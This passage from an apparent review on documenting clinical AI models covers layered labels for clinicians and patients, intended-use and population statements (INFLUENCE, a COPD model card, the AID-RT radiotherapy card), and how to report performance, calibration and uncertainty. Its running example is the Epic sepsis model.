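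A doctor might understandably enter 70 as the age of a fit 80-year-old, but the result is a prediction for a 70-year-old, and nobody has shown that it holds for a fit person of 80. The documentation could warn against this if its writers know it happens. Several AI experts suggested looking for misuse in practice sessions, which seems a better way to find such problems than asking clinicians what they would like to read.

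Most of the clinicians felt unable to assess a model themselves and relied on its developers, or on review boards and other bodies that approve tools. One clinician wanted clearer rules for testing models, like the phases of a drug trial. A short document may be enough for clinicians who leave the checking to others, but only if a committee or regulator has studied the longer one.

### What patients add

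Clinicians may also have to explain a model to patients. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), 31 of 42 participants thought it important for a health professional to explain how a decision followed from an AI result. Some of the heart patients whom Yoo and colleagues interviewed would have preferred a conversation to a label. Others wanted to know what would happen when the model was wrong, and one pointed out that 88% accuracy leaves a patient wondering about the other 12%.

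Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 US patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Each patient saw 16 pairs of labels and chose one from each pair. Regulatory approval, high performance, oversight by a health professional, and a stated benefit over usual care each made patients 14% to 19% more likely to trust a device and 13% to 18% more likely to accept it. Details of data privacy and of how the company would manage safety had less influence.

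The experiment measured whether labels raise trust, not whether they help patients to trust the right devices. For three of the four facts, it compared a favourable statement with no statement. Yoo and colleagues noticed that some of their participants seemed to stop thinking about a device once they saw that a regulator had cleared it, and a label could exploit that tendency even if everything on it were true.

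*From assistance to autonomy* (2026) describes a webcast that the US Food and Drug Administration held in January 2026, where researchers presented prototype labels for heart devices and 12 core items that patients need.

### One fact in three layers

The Duke mortality model, whose alerts became less reliable when fewer patients died, can show how layered documentation works. A documentation team might record that one fact as follows (the figures are real, but the control in the last row is imaginary):

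| Reader | How the fact might appear |
|---|---|
| Clinician | About one alert in twelve is for a patient who will die during this stay. The model misses about four deaths in ten, so a patient without an alert may still be at risk. |
| Data scientist | With the threshold set for 60% sensitivity, positive predictive value was 12% in the 2014–2015 data and 8.5% in the 2019 silent run. The death rate fell from 3.0% to 1.6%. AUC was 0.87 and 0.86. |
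| Regulator | Risk: where fewer patients die, a larger share of alerts is false, and staff may start to ignore them. Evidence: the 2019 silent run. Control: each hospital measures the share of true alerts before use and every six months afterwards. |

All three entries depend on the same test, so the team must update them together. If the team corrects only the technical layer, clinicians will keep using an old figure.

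The team must also decide what to show first, which is hard because many readers will read no further. In the prototype by Yoo and colleagues, the accuracy screen for a heart-monitoring watch begins with how many of the watch's positive predictions are correct, 84 out of 100. Sensitivity is behind a "read more" button, so a patient who does not press it will not learn how many episodes the watch fails to detect.

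*Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layered label developed within a committee of the American Psychiatric Association. The first layer is for everyone, in language that an 11- or 12-year-old could read. Clinicians can open further details, such as the model's design and the methods of any clinical studies. The first layer covers whether a professional should supervise the tool, but whether the clinician can override it is in the second. Patients might want the override information in the first layer too, given how much oversight mattered to those in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues.

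Moon and colleagues have not yet tested whether their label improves understanding or decisions. The only support for layering in the Dutch interviews is that clinicians and experts said they wanted it.

### Do labels change clinicians' decisions?

No published trial appears to have compared the decisions of clinicians who were given a label with those of clinicians who were not. The nearest evidence comes from *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024), in which clinicians chose treatments using randomised trial results and estimates from a machine-learning model. They received the information in stages, and tended to follow the model's estimates before they knew how it had been trained or validated. They adjusted their decisions when they learned about the model's quality, but most could not explain the quality checks they had taken into account.

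The facts on a label can therefore probably influence a treatment decision even when the clinician does not understand them well. This is mixed support for using labels to make clinicians better judges of models. The study advises against leaving each clinician to appraise each model, and favours screening by regulators, on-screen warnings and better training.

Leaving the information out does not seem to make doctors cautious either. In the experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), participants were not told whether the AI system had been tested. The researchers thought the participants had probably assumed that it was validated and free of errors.

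More experiments have tested explanations of single predictions, which give clinicians different information from a label. Healthcare Dive reports a randomised study in which clinicians diagnosed patients described in short written cases. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 when it came with image-based explanations. A systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points, a difference that could be due to chance. A label that named the bias might have worked better, but the study did not test one.

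A wider review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), found that clinicians often could not tell correct AI recommendations from incorrect ones, and that explanations had mixed effects. Labels have the further limitation that they describe a model's performance over many patients, so a doctor who knows that one alert in twelve is correct still has to work out which one.

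In a pilot study by Alattal and colleagues, eight clinicians assessed ten artificial patient records, then saw the model's answer with its confidence and an explanation. In five of the six cases where they had disagreed with the model, they changed their diagnosis to match it. This improved their accuracy overall, mostly because they had been rating too many low-risk patients as high-risk. But for one high-risk patient, they changed a correct diagnosis to the model's incorrect one. All the clinicians saw the answer and the explanation together, so the pilot cannot show which persuaded them.

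## How should documentation state intended use and population?

A doctor needs to know whether a model suits the decision and the patient at hand before deciding how far to trust its score. They should be able to tell from the statement of intended use and the description of the patients whose data were used to develop the model.

### The parts of an intended-use statement

The intended-use section of the 2018 model card covers tasks, users and uses to avoid. A clinical model needs more, because a score that helps at one point in a patient's care may mislead at another. A usable statement has six parts:

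- **The decision it informs.** "Predicts death in hospital" only describes an output. "Helps to decide whether to talk to a patient about the goals of care" names a decision, and it is the one the Duke team had in mind for their mortality model.
- **The user.** A palliative-care specialist and a newly qualified doctor may need different warnings about the same score.
- **The moment of use.** The Duke scores, for example, arrive too late for decisions at admission.
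- **The setting.** Wards, outpatient clinics and intensive-care units treat different patients and record different data about them.
- **The action expected.** The user needs to know what to do about a high score, and whether a low one should change anything. Without this, a hospital cannot work out how many staff it needs.
- **The uses ruled out.** These should be the misuses that a sensible person might attempt, each with a reason. A reader who knows the reason can also recognise similar misuses that nobody thought to list.

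### How INFLUENCE came to be misapplied

INFLUENCE is a Dutch tool for women who have finished curative treatment for breast cancer. Dutch guidelines recommend yearly check-ups for five years, whatever a woman's risk of the cancer returning. The tool estimates that risk so that she and her doctor can decide how often she needs to be seen.

In 2022, Zhao and colleagues published a review of web tools for treatment decisions. According to Mingels and colleagues, the review applied INFLUENCE to decisions about primary therapy, the first treatment for the cancer, and this led to inadequate treatment recommendations. Mingels and colleagues do not mention any patient who received the wrong treatment, so the case is evidence that experts can mistake a tool's purpose, but not that patients were harmed.

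In the original report, *Improved risk estimation of locoregional recurrence, secondary contralateral tumors and distant metastases*, Völkel, Hueting and colleagues (2021) stated in the abstract that INFLUENCE 2.0 was meant to support decisions about personalised follow-up after curative treatment. The limit on its use was much harder to find. In the discussion, in a passage comparing statistical methods, they noted that the online calculator was "explicitly not meant to be used for what-if scenarios", but they did not add that such scenarios include comparing treatments.

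The calculator's design makes it easy to mistake a difference in predicted risk for the benefit of a treatment. Its inputs include chemotherapy, radiotherapy and the type of surgery, so a user can change chemotherapy from "no" to "yes" and see the predicted risk change. In the 2021 model, women who had chemotherapy developed distant metastases at about two-thirds the rate of women who did not but were otherwise alike on the model's inputs (a hazard ratio of 0.68). This ratio combines the effect of the drugs with other differences between the women, because doctors chose who received chemotherapy, partly for reasons that the model does not include, such as a woman's general health, and changing an input cannot separate the two.

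The 2024 version can be misread in a similar way. Van Maaren, Hueting and colleagues (2024), in *The INFLUENCE 3.0 model*, attribute its link between immediate breast reconstruction and recurrence to women with a better outlook having reconstruction more often. A surgeon who changed the reconstruction input would see a different predicted risk, but the operation itself may not cause that difference.

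A clear statement of when to use INFLUENCE might have prevented the confusion. Several of its inputs, such as the pathological stage of the tumour, come from tissue that a surgeon has already removed. Readers would have known from the words "Use after surgery, once the pathology report is complete" that INFLUENCE could not guide the choice of first treatment unless they guessed some of the inputs.

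Van Maaren and colleagues now state that nobody should use the tool for treatment decisions, because treatment was not allocated at random. This warning appears in the discussion and conclusion of a journal paper, which someone using the calculator may never open. The calculator's own page, Evidencio's *INFLUENCE 3.0*, states that the results are intended to help tailor follow-up. It also states that this copy is not a medical device and links to one that is. Two copies of one model can therefore differ in legal status, so the documentation needs to identify which copy it covers.

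### Three populations that documents blur

"The model's population" can mean the people in the training data, the people in the validation data, or the people for whom the developers intend the model. For INFLUENCE 3.0 these are different groups:

| Population | Who they are |
|---|---|
| Training | 59,785 women in the Dutch national cancer registry who had surgery for non-metastatic breast cancer diagnosed between 2012 and 2016 |
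| Validation | First, repeated random samples of the same women; later, 8,548 women treated at one Belgian university hospital between 2000 and 2018 |
| Intended use | Women planning their follow-up after curative surgery, initially in the Netherlands, except those with hereditary breast cancer |

A model's training data may include patients who are outside its intended population. The registry data had no information on genetic predisposition, so the training data probably included some women with hereditary cancer. These women are still outside the intended population because the model cannot account for a major cause of their risk.

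*Belgian validation of the INFLUENCE 3.0 model* (van der Vorst, Grimberg and colleagues, 2026) shows why a reader needs to know who the test patients were. Among women who had no drug treatment before surgery, 57% of the Belgian group had an operation to clear the lymph nodes in the armpit, compared with 15% of the Dutch training group. More than half of these Belgian women were diagnosed before 2010, a period the Dutch training data do not cover.

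The model predicted the return of cancer in the same breast or nearby nodes almost as well in these women as in the Netherlands, with a five-year AUC of 0.73 compared with 0.77. For a new cancer in the other breast, the AUC was 0.53 compared with 0.68, little better than guessing. Van der Vorst and colleagues could not pinpoint the cause, and the group had only 86 such cancers, so the difference in patients may not explain the drop. Describing INFLUENCE 3.0 as "externally validated in 8,548 patients" would be accurate, but it would omit that one of the model's two predictions failed for most of them.

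For a given patient, the intended population shows whether the developers meant the model for people like her. The training data show whether the model was trained on data from such people, and the validation data show how well it predicted for them.

### Does this patient fit?

Inclusion criteria are the conditions people had to meet to enter a dataset. Exclusion criteria remove some people who would otherwise have qualified. A clinician needs to know both, because a calculator will usually produce a number for anyone whose details can be entered, even someone the criteria would have kept out of the dataset.

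Suppose a woman of 45 had chemotherapy before surgery for a T4 tumour, one that has grown into the skin or chest wall. INFLUENCE 2.0 does not suit her, because Völkel and colleagues excluded everyone who had drug treatment before surgery and included only tumours of stages T1 to T3. Version 3.0 covers both, and the relevant part of its training data included 772 women with T4 tumours. But if she has an inherited mutation, she is outside the intended use of that version too. Her doctor needs the stated criteria to work this out, because the tool's name and AUC do not show it.

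Documentation should give the number of patients in important groups as well as the eligibility criteria, because a patient can meet the criteria yet belong to a group that was rare in the training data. Women with T3 tumours were eligible for the training data of version 2.0 but made up only 2% of it (288 of 13,494). A doctor with such a patient would see that she was eligible and might not realise how little evidence there was about women like her. One of the Dutch clinicians raised a similar problem with Mingels and colleagues, asking whether a model trained only on patients at one stage of lymph-node spread would suit a patient at the next.

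The reasons for exclusions also matter. Völkel and colleagues also removed women with missing data rather than estimate the missing values, because they judged that they had enough women with complete records. This leaves doctors with less evidence that the model works for the excluded women, though it is not evidence that the model fails for them.

### A worked example for lung disease

Lohachab, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*, propose a model card for clinical AI, within a framework that also controls its versions. Their example is a model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. It estimates the risk of a moderate or severe exacerbation, or flare-up, within 12 months. The values in the card are illustrative, so it demonstrates the template and is not evidence about how well a real model works. Its entries on use and population are:

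| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clinical function and intended purpose | "decision_support" for both |
| Target patients | Adults aged 40 or over with confirmed COPD and at least 12 months of records |
| Setting | Hospital outpatient care |
| Uses ruled out | Diagnosing COPD; telling it apart from asthma; grading its severity |
| Patients ruled out | Children; people without confirmed COPD; people with too short a record |
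| Warning | The output is a risk estimate, not a diagnosis, and needs clinical judgement |

A clinician can settle many cases from these entries. A 62-year-old outpatient diagnosed last week fits if the hospital has records on him from the previous year. A woman who has had COPD for ten years but moved to the area in the spring does not fit, because her record at the hospital is too short. The rule is sensible because a short record may omit flare-ups treated at another hospital, making a patient look healthier than she is.

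The exclusions also mention only children, so they omit a 35-year-old with COPD, who is too young for the target group. A hurried doctor who checked only the exclusions would conclude that the model applied to this patient. Writers can avoid this by checking that the exclusions cover every patient who fails an inclusion rule.

The card also describes the training and test data separately from the intended population. The illustrative dataset has 12,438 patients from a single hospital network between 2018 and 2023, split 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The test patients would therefore come from the same network as the training patients, and the card lists the lack of external validation among its caveats.

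### Letting another hospital select the same patients

A doctor will understand "adults with confirmed COPD", but the phrase doesn't specify which database records to select. Hospitals may record the disease under different codes, and each may have several codes for its subtypes. The OMOP common data model is a standard that puts records from different hospitals into the same tables and translates local codes into a shared vocabulary.

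In that vocabulary, COPD is concept 255573. The example card specifies this concept "and descendants", which are the more specific diagnoses beneath it. A second hospital that has converted its records can search for patients who have any of these codes, are aged 40 or over, and have 12 months of earlier records. It can then count the patients to whom the model would apply and compare them with the development group before it buys anything. Lohachab and colleagues mention an existing tool for this, ATLAS, and two European networks whose members already use OMOP.

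Sharing codes lets hospitals apply the same selection rule, but it doesn't guarantee that their patients are alike. The written definition of the target group requires a confirmed diagnosis, while the coded rule accepts a single occurrence of the code. If one hospital enters the code only after a breathing test and another enters it on suspicion, the same search will find different kinds of patient. The coded criteria listed by Lohachab and colleagues also don't mention outpatients, so a hospital that used only those criteria would select inpatients too. Documentation should include both the coded definition and the plain-language one, and someone should check that they match.

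### From a vague purpose to a precise one

The weakest entry in the card is the purpose. "Decision_support" is true of almost every clinical model and doesn't identify a decision. Nor do Lohachab and colleagues describe a separate field for the user, the moment of use or the action expected. A documentation team could replace the entry with something like this (the user, moment and actions are invented, since only the people who run a clinic can settle them):

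> This model helps respiratory doctors and specialist nurses in hospital outpatient clinics decide who needs an earlier review. Use it at the end of a routine appointment for patients aged 40 or over with confirmed COPD and at least 12 months of records. The score is the estimated risk of a moderate or severe flare-up in the next 12 months. If the score is above the clinic's agreed threshold, check the patient's treatment and offer an appointment within three months. Do not cancel or delay an appointment because of a low score. Do not use the score to diagnose COPD, tell it apart from asthma, grade its severity or choose between treatments.

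The new version is much longer, but each sentence states something a reader can check. A manager can estimate how many extra appointments the clinic would need, and a reviewer can ask for evidence from outpatients rather than inpatients. The last exclusion applies the lesson of INFLUENCE, because a model that predicts flare-ups under existing treatment cannot show which treatment would prevent them.

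### What a specialty template adds

A general template leaves the people who fill it in to work out which details matter in their field. The radiotherapy card AID-RT specifies many of these details in its 198 fields. Barragán-Montero and colleagues started with a general template from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and 16 radiotherapy experts from 13 institutions revised it over five rounds. About 70% of the fields would suit any radiotherapy model. The rest are for three tasks: producing a synthetic CT scan from another kind of image, outlining organs and tumours, and predicting the radiation dose.

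The largest additions concern the data. For an imaging model, the population description has to cover the scans as well as the patients, since a model may do badly on images from a scanner with different settings. A general model card has a place for instruments, but AID-RT has separate fields for scan settings, image resolution and the patient's position. Another compulsory field covers the reference standard, meaning the answers the developers treated as correct (such as outlines that doctors drew by hand), and how the developers checked those answers. The description of patients includes cancer stage and diagnostic codes as well as age and sex.

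AID-RT also defines more precisely what one card covers. "Model" means the whole sequence from input to usable output, including any processing before and after the part that learned from data. If a product sends brain scans to one model and pelvic scans to another, each model should have its own card. The model's scope, regulatory clearance and observed limitations are compulsory fields. The evaluation section can be repeated for each new dataset, which keeps a hospital's own tests separate from the developer's.

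Barragán-Montero and colleagues delayed wider industry involvement until the fourth round so that clinicians and researchers could first decide what they wanted to ask. After suppliers objected, the group made contact details and some facts about the model's architecture optional. It rightly kept scan settings compulsory, because a hospital needs to know whether its own images resemble the training data.

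AID-RT adds this precision only for some kinds of model. A team documenting a model that predicts a patient's outcome would get only the general fields. Most entries are still free text, so a writer could fill in "Model scope" as vaguely as the purpose in the COPD card. Barragán-Montero and colleagues have tried the digital form on three examples but have not tested whether hospitals that receive a completed card choose more suitable models.

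## What should documentation show about performance?

A model may suit the patient and the decision and still predict badly. The performance figure readers are most likely to find is the AUC, but they cannot calculate from it how many alerts a hospital's nurses will receive, how many of those will be false, or how many patients will fall ill without an alert.

### From ranking to alerts

Once a hospital has chosen an alert threshold, each patient falls into one of four groups. True positives have the outcome and the model flags them. False negatives have the outcome and the model misses them. False positives are people without the outcome whom the model flags, and true negatives are people without it whom the model leaves alone. The three measures already mentioned come from counting these groups:

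- **Sensitivity** = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives), the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags.
- **Specificity** = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives), the share of people without the outcome whom the model leaves alone.
- **Positive predictive value** = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives), the share of alerts that are right.

Suppose two hospitals each use a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85% on 10,000 patients. The outcome occurs in 5% of patients at the first hospital and 1% at the second.

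| | Outcome in 5% | Outcome in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 500 | 100 |
| True alerts (80% of them) | 400 | 80 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 20 |
| Patients without the outcome | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| False alerts (15% of them) | 1,425 | 1,485 |
| Positive predictive value | 400 ÷ 1,825 = 22% | 80 ÷ 1,565 = 5% |

Staff at the first hospital check between four and five patients for each true case, and staff at the second check about twenty. The model has the same sensitivity and specificity at both hospitals and could have the same AUC. Staff at the second hospital check more patients because it has more healthy patients for each true case, and 15% of healthy patients set off an alert at both hospitals.

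Some other measures look impressive whenever an outcome is rare. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) warns about accuracy, the share of all patients a model classifies correctly. At the second hospital, a model that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate. Negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who don't have the outcome, has the same weakness. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model in two emergency departments in Houston. Its negative predictive value was 97.7%, compared with 98% for randomly generated alerts.

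Documentation also has to state the threshold used and the patients tested for each performance figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compares two tests of an Epic model that predicts death within a year. At the same threshold of 45, the model's sensitivity was 63% in people with metastatic cancer and 23% in the general population aged 65 and over.

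### Do the predicted risks match what happens?

A hospital that uses a model only to raise alerts can manage with a good ranking and a well-chosen threshold. A doctor who tells a patient that her risk is 40% needs the number itself to be right. To check calibration, testers group patients with similar predicted risks and compare the predictions with what happened. Here is an invented example with 10,000 patients:

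| Predicted risk of death | Patients | Deaths predicted | Deaths observed | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,000 | 70 | 140 | 2% |
| 5% | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 5% |
| 20% | 800 | 160 | 120 | 15% |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 50 | 25% |
| All | 10,000 | 410 | 410 | 4.1% |

The model predicted 410 deaths and 410 people died, so the ratio of observed to expected events is 1, the ideal value. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (2026) describes this ratio as a summary of overall calibration. But the model predicts a 40% risk for the sickest group, whose actual risk is 25%, and half the actual risk for the healthiest group. The AUC would not reveal either error, because the model still ranks the four groups in the right order.

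*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* (2026) sets out four levels of calibration, the lowest of which is agreement between predicted and observed risk on average. A reader can be confident that decisions based on the predictions will not do harm only at the third level, where predicted and observed risk match within each band of risk. Documentation should therefore show predicted and observed risk for every band, in a table or graph, as well as the average.

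Epic's sepsis scores are not probabilities and would mislead anyone who read them as percentages. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. When the scores were treated as percentages, they differed from the observed risk by about 5 percentage points on average. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of visits, so the average error was larger than the average risk. Most of the studies of Epic's models that Patel and colleagues reviewed did not report calibration, which is how closely predicted risk matches observed risk.

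### How certain are the figures, and for whom?

A model's results would differ slightly in another sample of patients. A 95% confidence interval gives a range that allows for this. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For sensitivity, the interval's width depends mainly on how many people had the outcome. A model that catches 400 of 500 cases and one that catches 8 of 10 both have a sensitivity of 80%, but the interval is about 76% to 83% for the first and 49% to 94% for the second. The second model might therefore miss anywhere from about one case in twenty to half of them. Where the outcome occurs in 5% of people, a subgroup of 200 patients will contain only about ten cases.

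Subgroup results are still worth having, as those by age in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* show. The study tested version 2 of Epic's model at three hospitals around Boston, with the alert threshold at 25:

| Age | Stays with sepsis | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 0.87 | 35% | 23% |
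| 34 to 69 | 445 | 0.86 | 59% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 0.75 | 67% | 14% |

The model had its highest AUC in the youngest patients, but at the threshold the researchers used, it detected sepsis in only 19 of the 54 who had it (35%, with a confidence interval of roughly 24% to 49%). Even the top of that range is well below the figure for the oldest group, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A document that listed only the AUCs would lead readers to worry about older patients rather than younger ones.

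With very few cases, even a confidence interval can mislead. Dutta and colleagues report results for 1,397 patients admitted from obstetrics, only one of whom had sepsis under a definition used for national surveillance. The AUC was 0.04, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.05. The narrow interval makes the evidence of a terrible model look more precise than it is, because it was calculated by drawing repeatedly on the same patients, which cannot show how a second patient with sepsis would have scored. Under another definition, again with a single case, the AUC was 0.80. Documentation should give the number of cases beside every subgroup result. If there are only a handful, it should report the model's performance for that group as unknown.

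Age, sex and ethnicity are the usual subgroups, but the place of care can matter as much. In the same study, the AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly everyone in intensive care is very ill, which makes it harder to pick out the patients who will develop sepsis.

### The 2021 test of the Epic Sepsis Model

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model performed poorly when researchers eventually tested it, but its developer had reported much better figures. Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Epic developed and tested the model, which adds up weighted facts about a patient to produce a score, on 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018.

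University of Michigan researchers later found an AUC of only 0.63 using past stays at their own hospital. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the study covered 27,697 patients from December 2018 to October 2019. The researchers set the alert threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. The model raised an alert in 18% of the 38,455 stays, or about 6,900. About 830 of those stays involved sepsis, while about 1,700 other patients with sepsis had no alert.

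In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had counted cases as sepsis if hospitals billed them as sepsis, and billing practices vary. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. A later study supports this explanation. Dutta and colleagues report that other researchers, who identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, found an AUC of 0.83 for the same version.

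Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that Epic disputed the findings, arguing that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. Epic said that a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses, and that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. It added that even in this test the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

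The point about thresholds is fair for false alerts, but a higher threshold would have missed more sepsis cases than the two-thirds already missed. It also could not have improved the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. The 183 patients are the strongest part of Epic's case, because the model is meant to find people whom doctors overlook. They made up about 7% of the patients with sepsis, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. Whether finding them justifies checking the alerts depends on how much work each check takes.

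Epic also said that customers had full access to information about the model. In a statement that appears in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, it said that over 2,300 hospitals and 48,000 clinics had access to its models and documentation. Those customers could read the developer's AUC, but they had no result from their own patients.

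### Did the model warn anyone in time?

Sepsis models recalculate their scores throughout a stay, so the result depends on which scores the testers count. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, demonstrated this with version 1 and 77,582 stays at Michigan:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
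| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row comes closest to what a doctor wants from an early warning, and there the model did no better than chance, despite its excellent result in the first row. One likely reason is that version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. There is also less information early in a stay. A simple comparison model that did not use these orders also got worse, but by less, from 0.60 to 0.51.

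In Houston, Ostermayer and colleagues found that half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. They also calculated the positive predictive value of the same 7,183 alerts in two ways. It was 7.6% when an alert counted as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours, and 31.4% when sepsis at any time during the stay counted. If a document gives a positive predictive value without the period it covers, readers can't tell which kind of figure it is.

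Performance also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. Patel and colleagues obtained the results for each hospital and list AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

Siwicki, however, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, reports a study at MetroHealth in Cleveland in which Epic's warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes for patients. This is compatible with the low AUCs, because the benefit of an alert also depends on how well staff respond to it, and even a much better model may not help a hospital that responds badly.

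### Version 2

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses decision trees, as the Duke mortality model does, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it first. They compared the systems at whatever threshold caught 60% of sepsis cases:

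| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14% on the same patients. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon. Michigan could not have used Emory's threshold of 37, because it needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share of cases.

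Any document about this model should include the last column. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up nearly a third of all sepsis cases. The AUC of 0.82 applies only to the remaining patients, and emergency department nurses should know that the model gives no usable warning for those excluded.

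Models also look more accurate when they are evaluated by patient rather than by score. In the Boston study, the AUC was 0.86 when the researchers used the highest relevant score from each stay, but 0.62 when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff, but when the Boston researchers simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53. An early false alert could silence a later correct one. Hospitals that silence repeat alerts therefore need results for the model with silencing switched on.

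Neither study was designed to test whether version 2 saves lives. Good results for version 2 also don't show how well version 1 performs, and many hospitals still use version 1. In August 2025, Epic counted more than 100 organisations still on version 1 and 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, using version 2.

### Claimed, independent and local results

A single box marked "AUC" invites the developer to fill it with the best available figure. The documentation should instead have separate places for the developer's own results, for tests by people with no part in building the model, and for tests on the adopting hospital's patients. For version 2 at Mass General Brigham, the three entries might be:

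| Who measured it | Patients | AUC | Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Three health systems that supplied the training data | 0.84 to 0.88 | 14% to 20% |
| Independent researchers | Four other health systems, after local retraining | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| The hospital group itself | 198,494 of its own visits in 2024, after local retraining, with scores hidden from clinicians | 0.89 | 20% |

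All three rows use the same definition of sepsis, which the comparison depends on. When Dutta and colleagues applied other definitions to the same scores, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. The other two rows support the developer's figures, which nobody could have confirmed from the first row alone. For version 1, the same table would have shown the developer's AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in the first row and an AUC of 0.63 below it.

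The template by Lohachab and colleagues separates claimed results from validated ones. In their illustrative card for lung disease, an AUC of 0.78 is marked "Claimed", and the entry for validated results is pending. A buyer can see from the pending entry which test to ask for.

Each figure also needs a source that readers can look up. Wong and colleagues give Epic's own range for version 2 as 0.83 to 0.86, citing a video call with two people at the company. Dutta and colleagues give the range as 0.84 to 0.88. The difference is small, but readers cannot tell which range is current, and only institutions with access can read Epic's written summaries of its models.

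Local testing can take a long time. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for retraining version 2 of its model, according to Patel and colleagues, and a small hospital may take years to collect that many. For such a hospital, the independent results in the documentation matter most, provided that they include similar hospitals.

### What counts as a good score?

The business analyst and the customer-facing employee who read the fraud FactSheet reasonably wanted to know the good and bad ranges for each measure, but no range would hold for every model. The AUC for one sepsis model changes with the ward, the definition of sepsis and the counting method. Positive predictive value changes with the frequency of the outcome. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work that suggested 60% as a sensible positive predictive value for sepsis alerts, yet at Mass General Brigham version 2 did not reach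 50% at any threshold. A hospital that required 60% would reject a model that hundreds of others have chosen to use.

Documentation can give readers more useful information than a range, starting with a comparison between the model and current practice. Ostermayer and colleagues argue that showing a model's worth requires testing it against clinicians working without it. If that is too difficult, a comparison with a simpler tool still helps. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, patient characteristics and past visits. Before patients met the criteria for sepsis, its AUC was 0.60, against 0.62 for version 1 of Epic's model. An AUC of 0.62 is low on its own, and the comparison suggests that a hospital would also gain little from choosing the more elaborate model over the simpler one.

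Readers also need results at the threshold in use, preferably as counts. From the figures that Dutta and colleagues report for a threshold of 9, a documentation team could write:

> Of every 1,000 hospital visits, about 29 involve sepsis. The model flags 212 visits, of which about 24 involve sepsis and 188 do not. It misses about 5 sepsis cases. Correct flags typically give 3 to 4 hours' warning.

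A customer-facing employee can defend every number in that statement, and a ward manager can judge whether the staff could cope with 212 checks.

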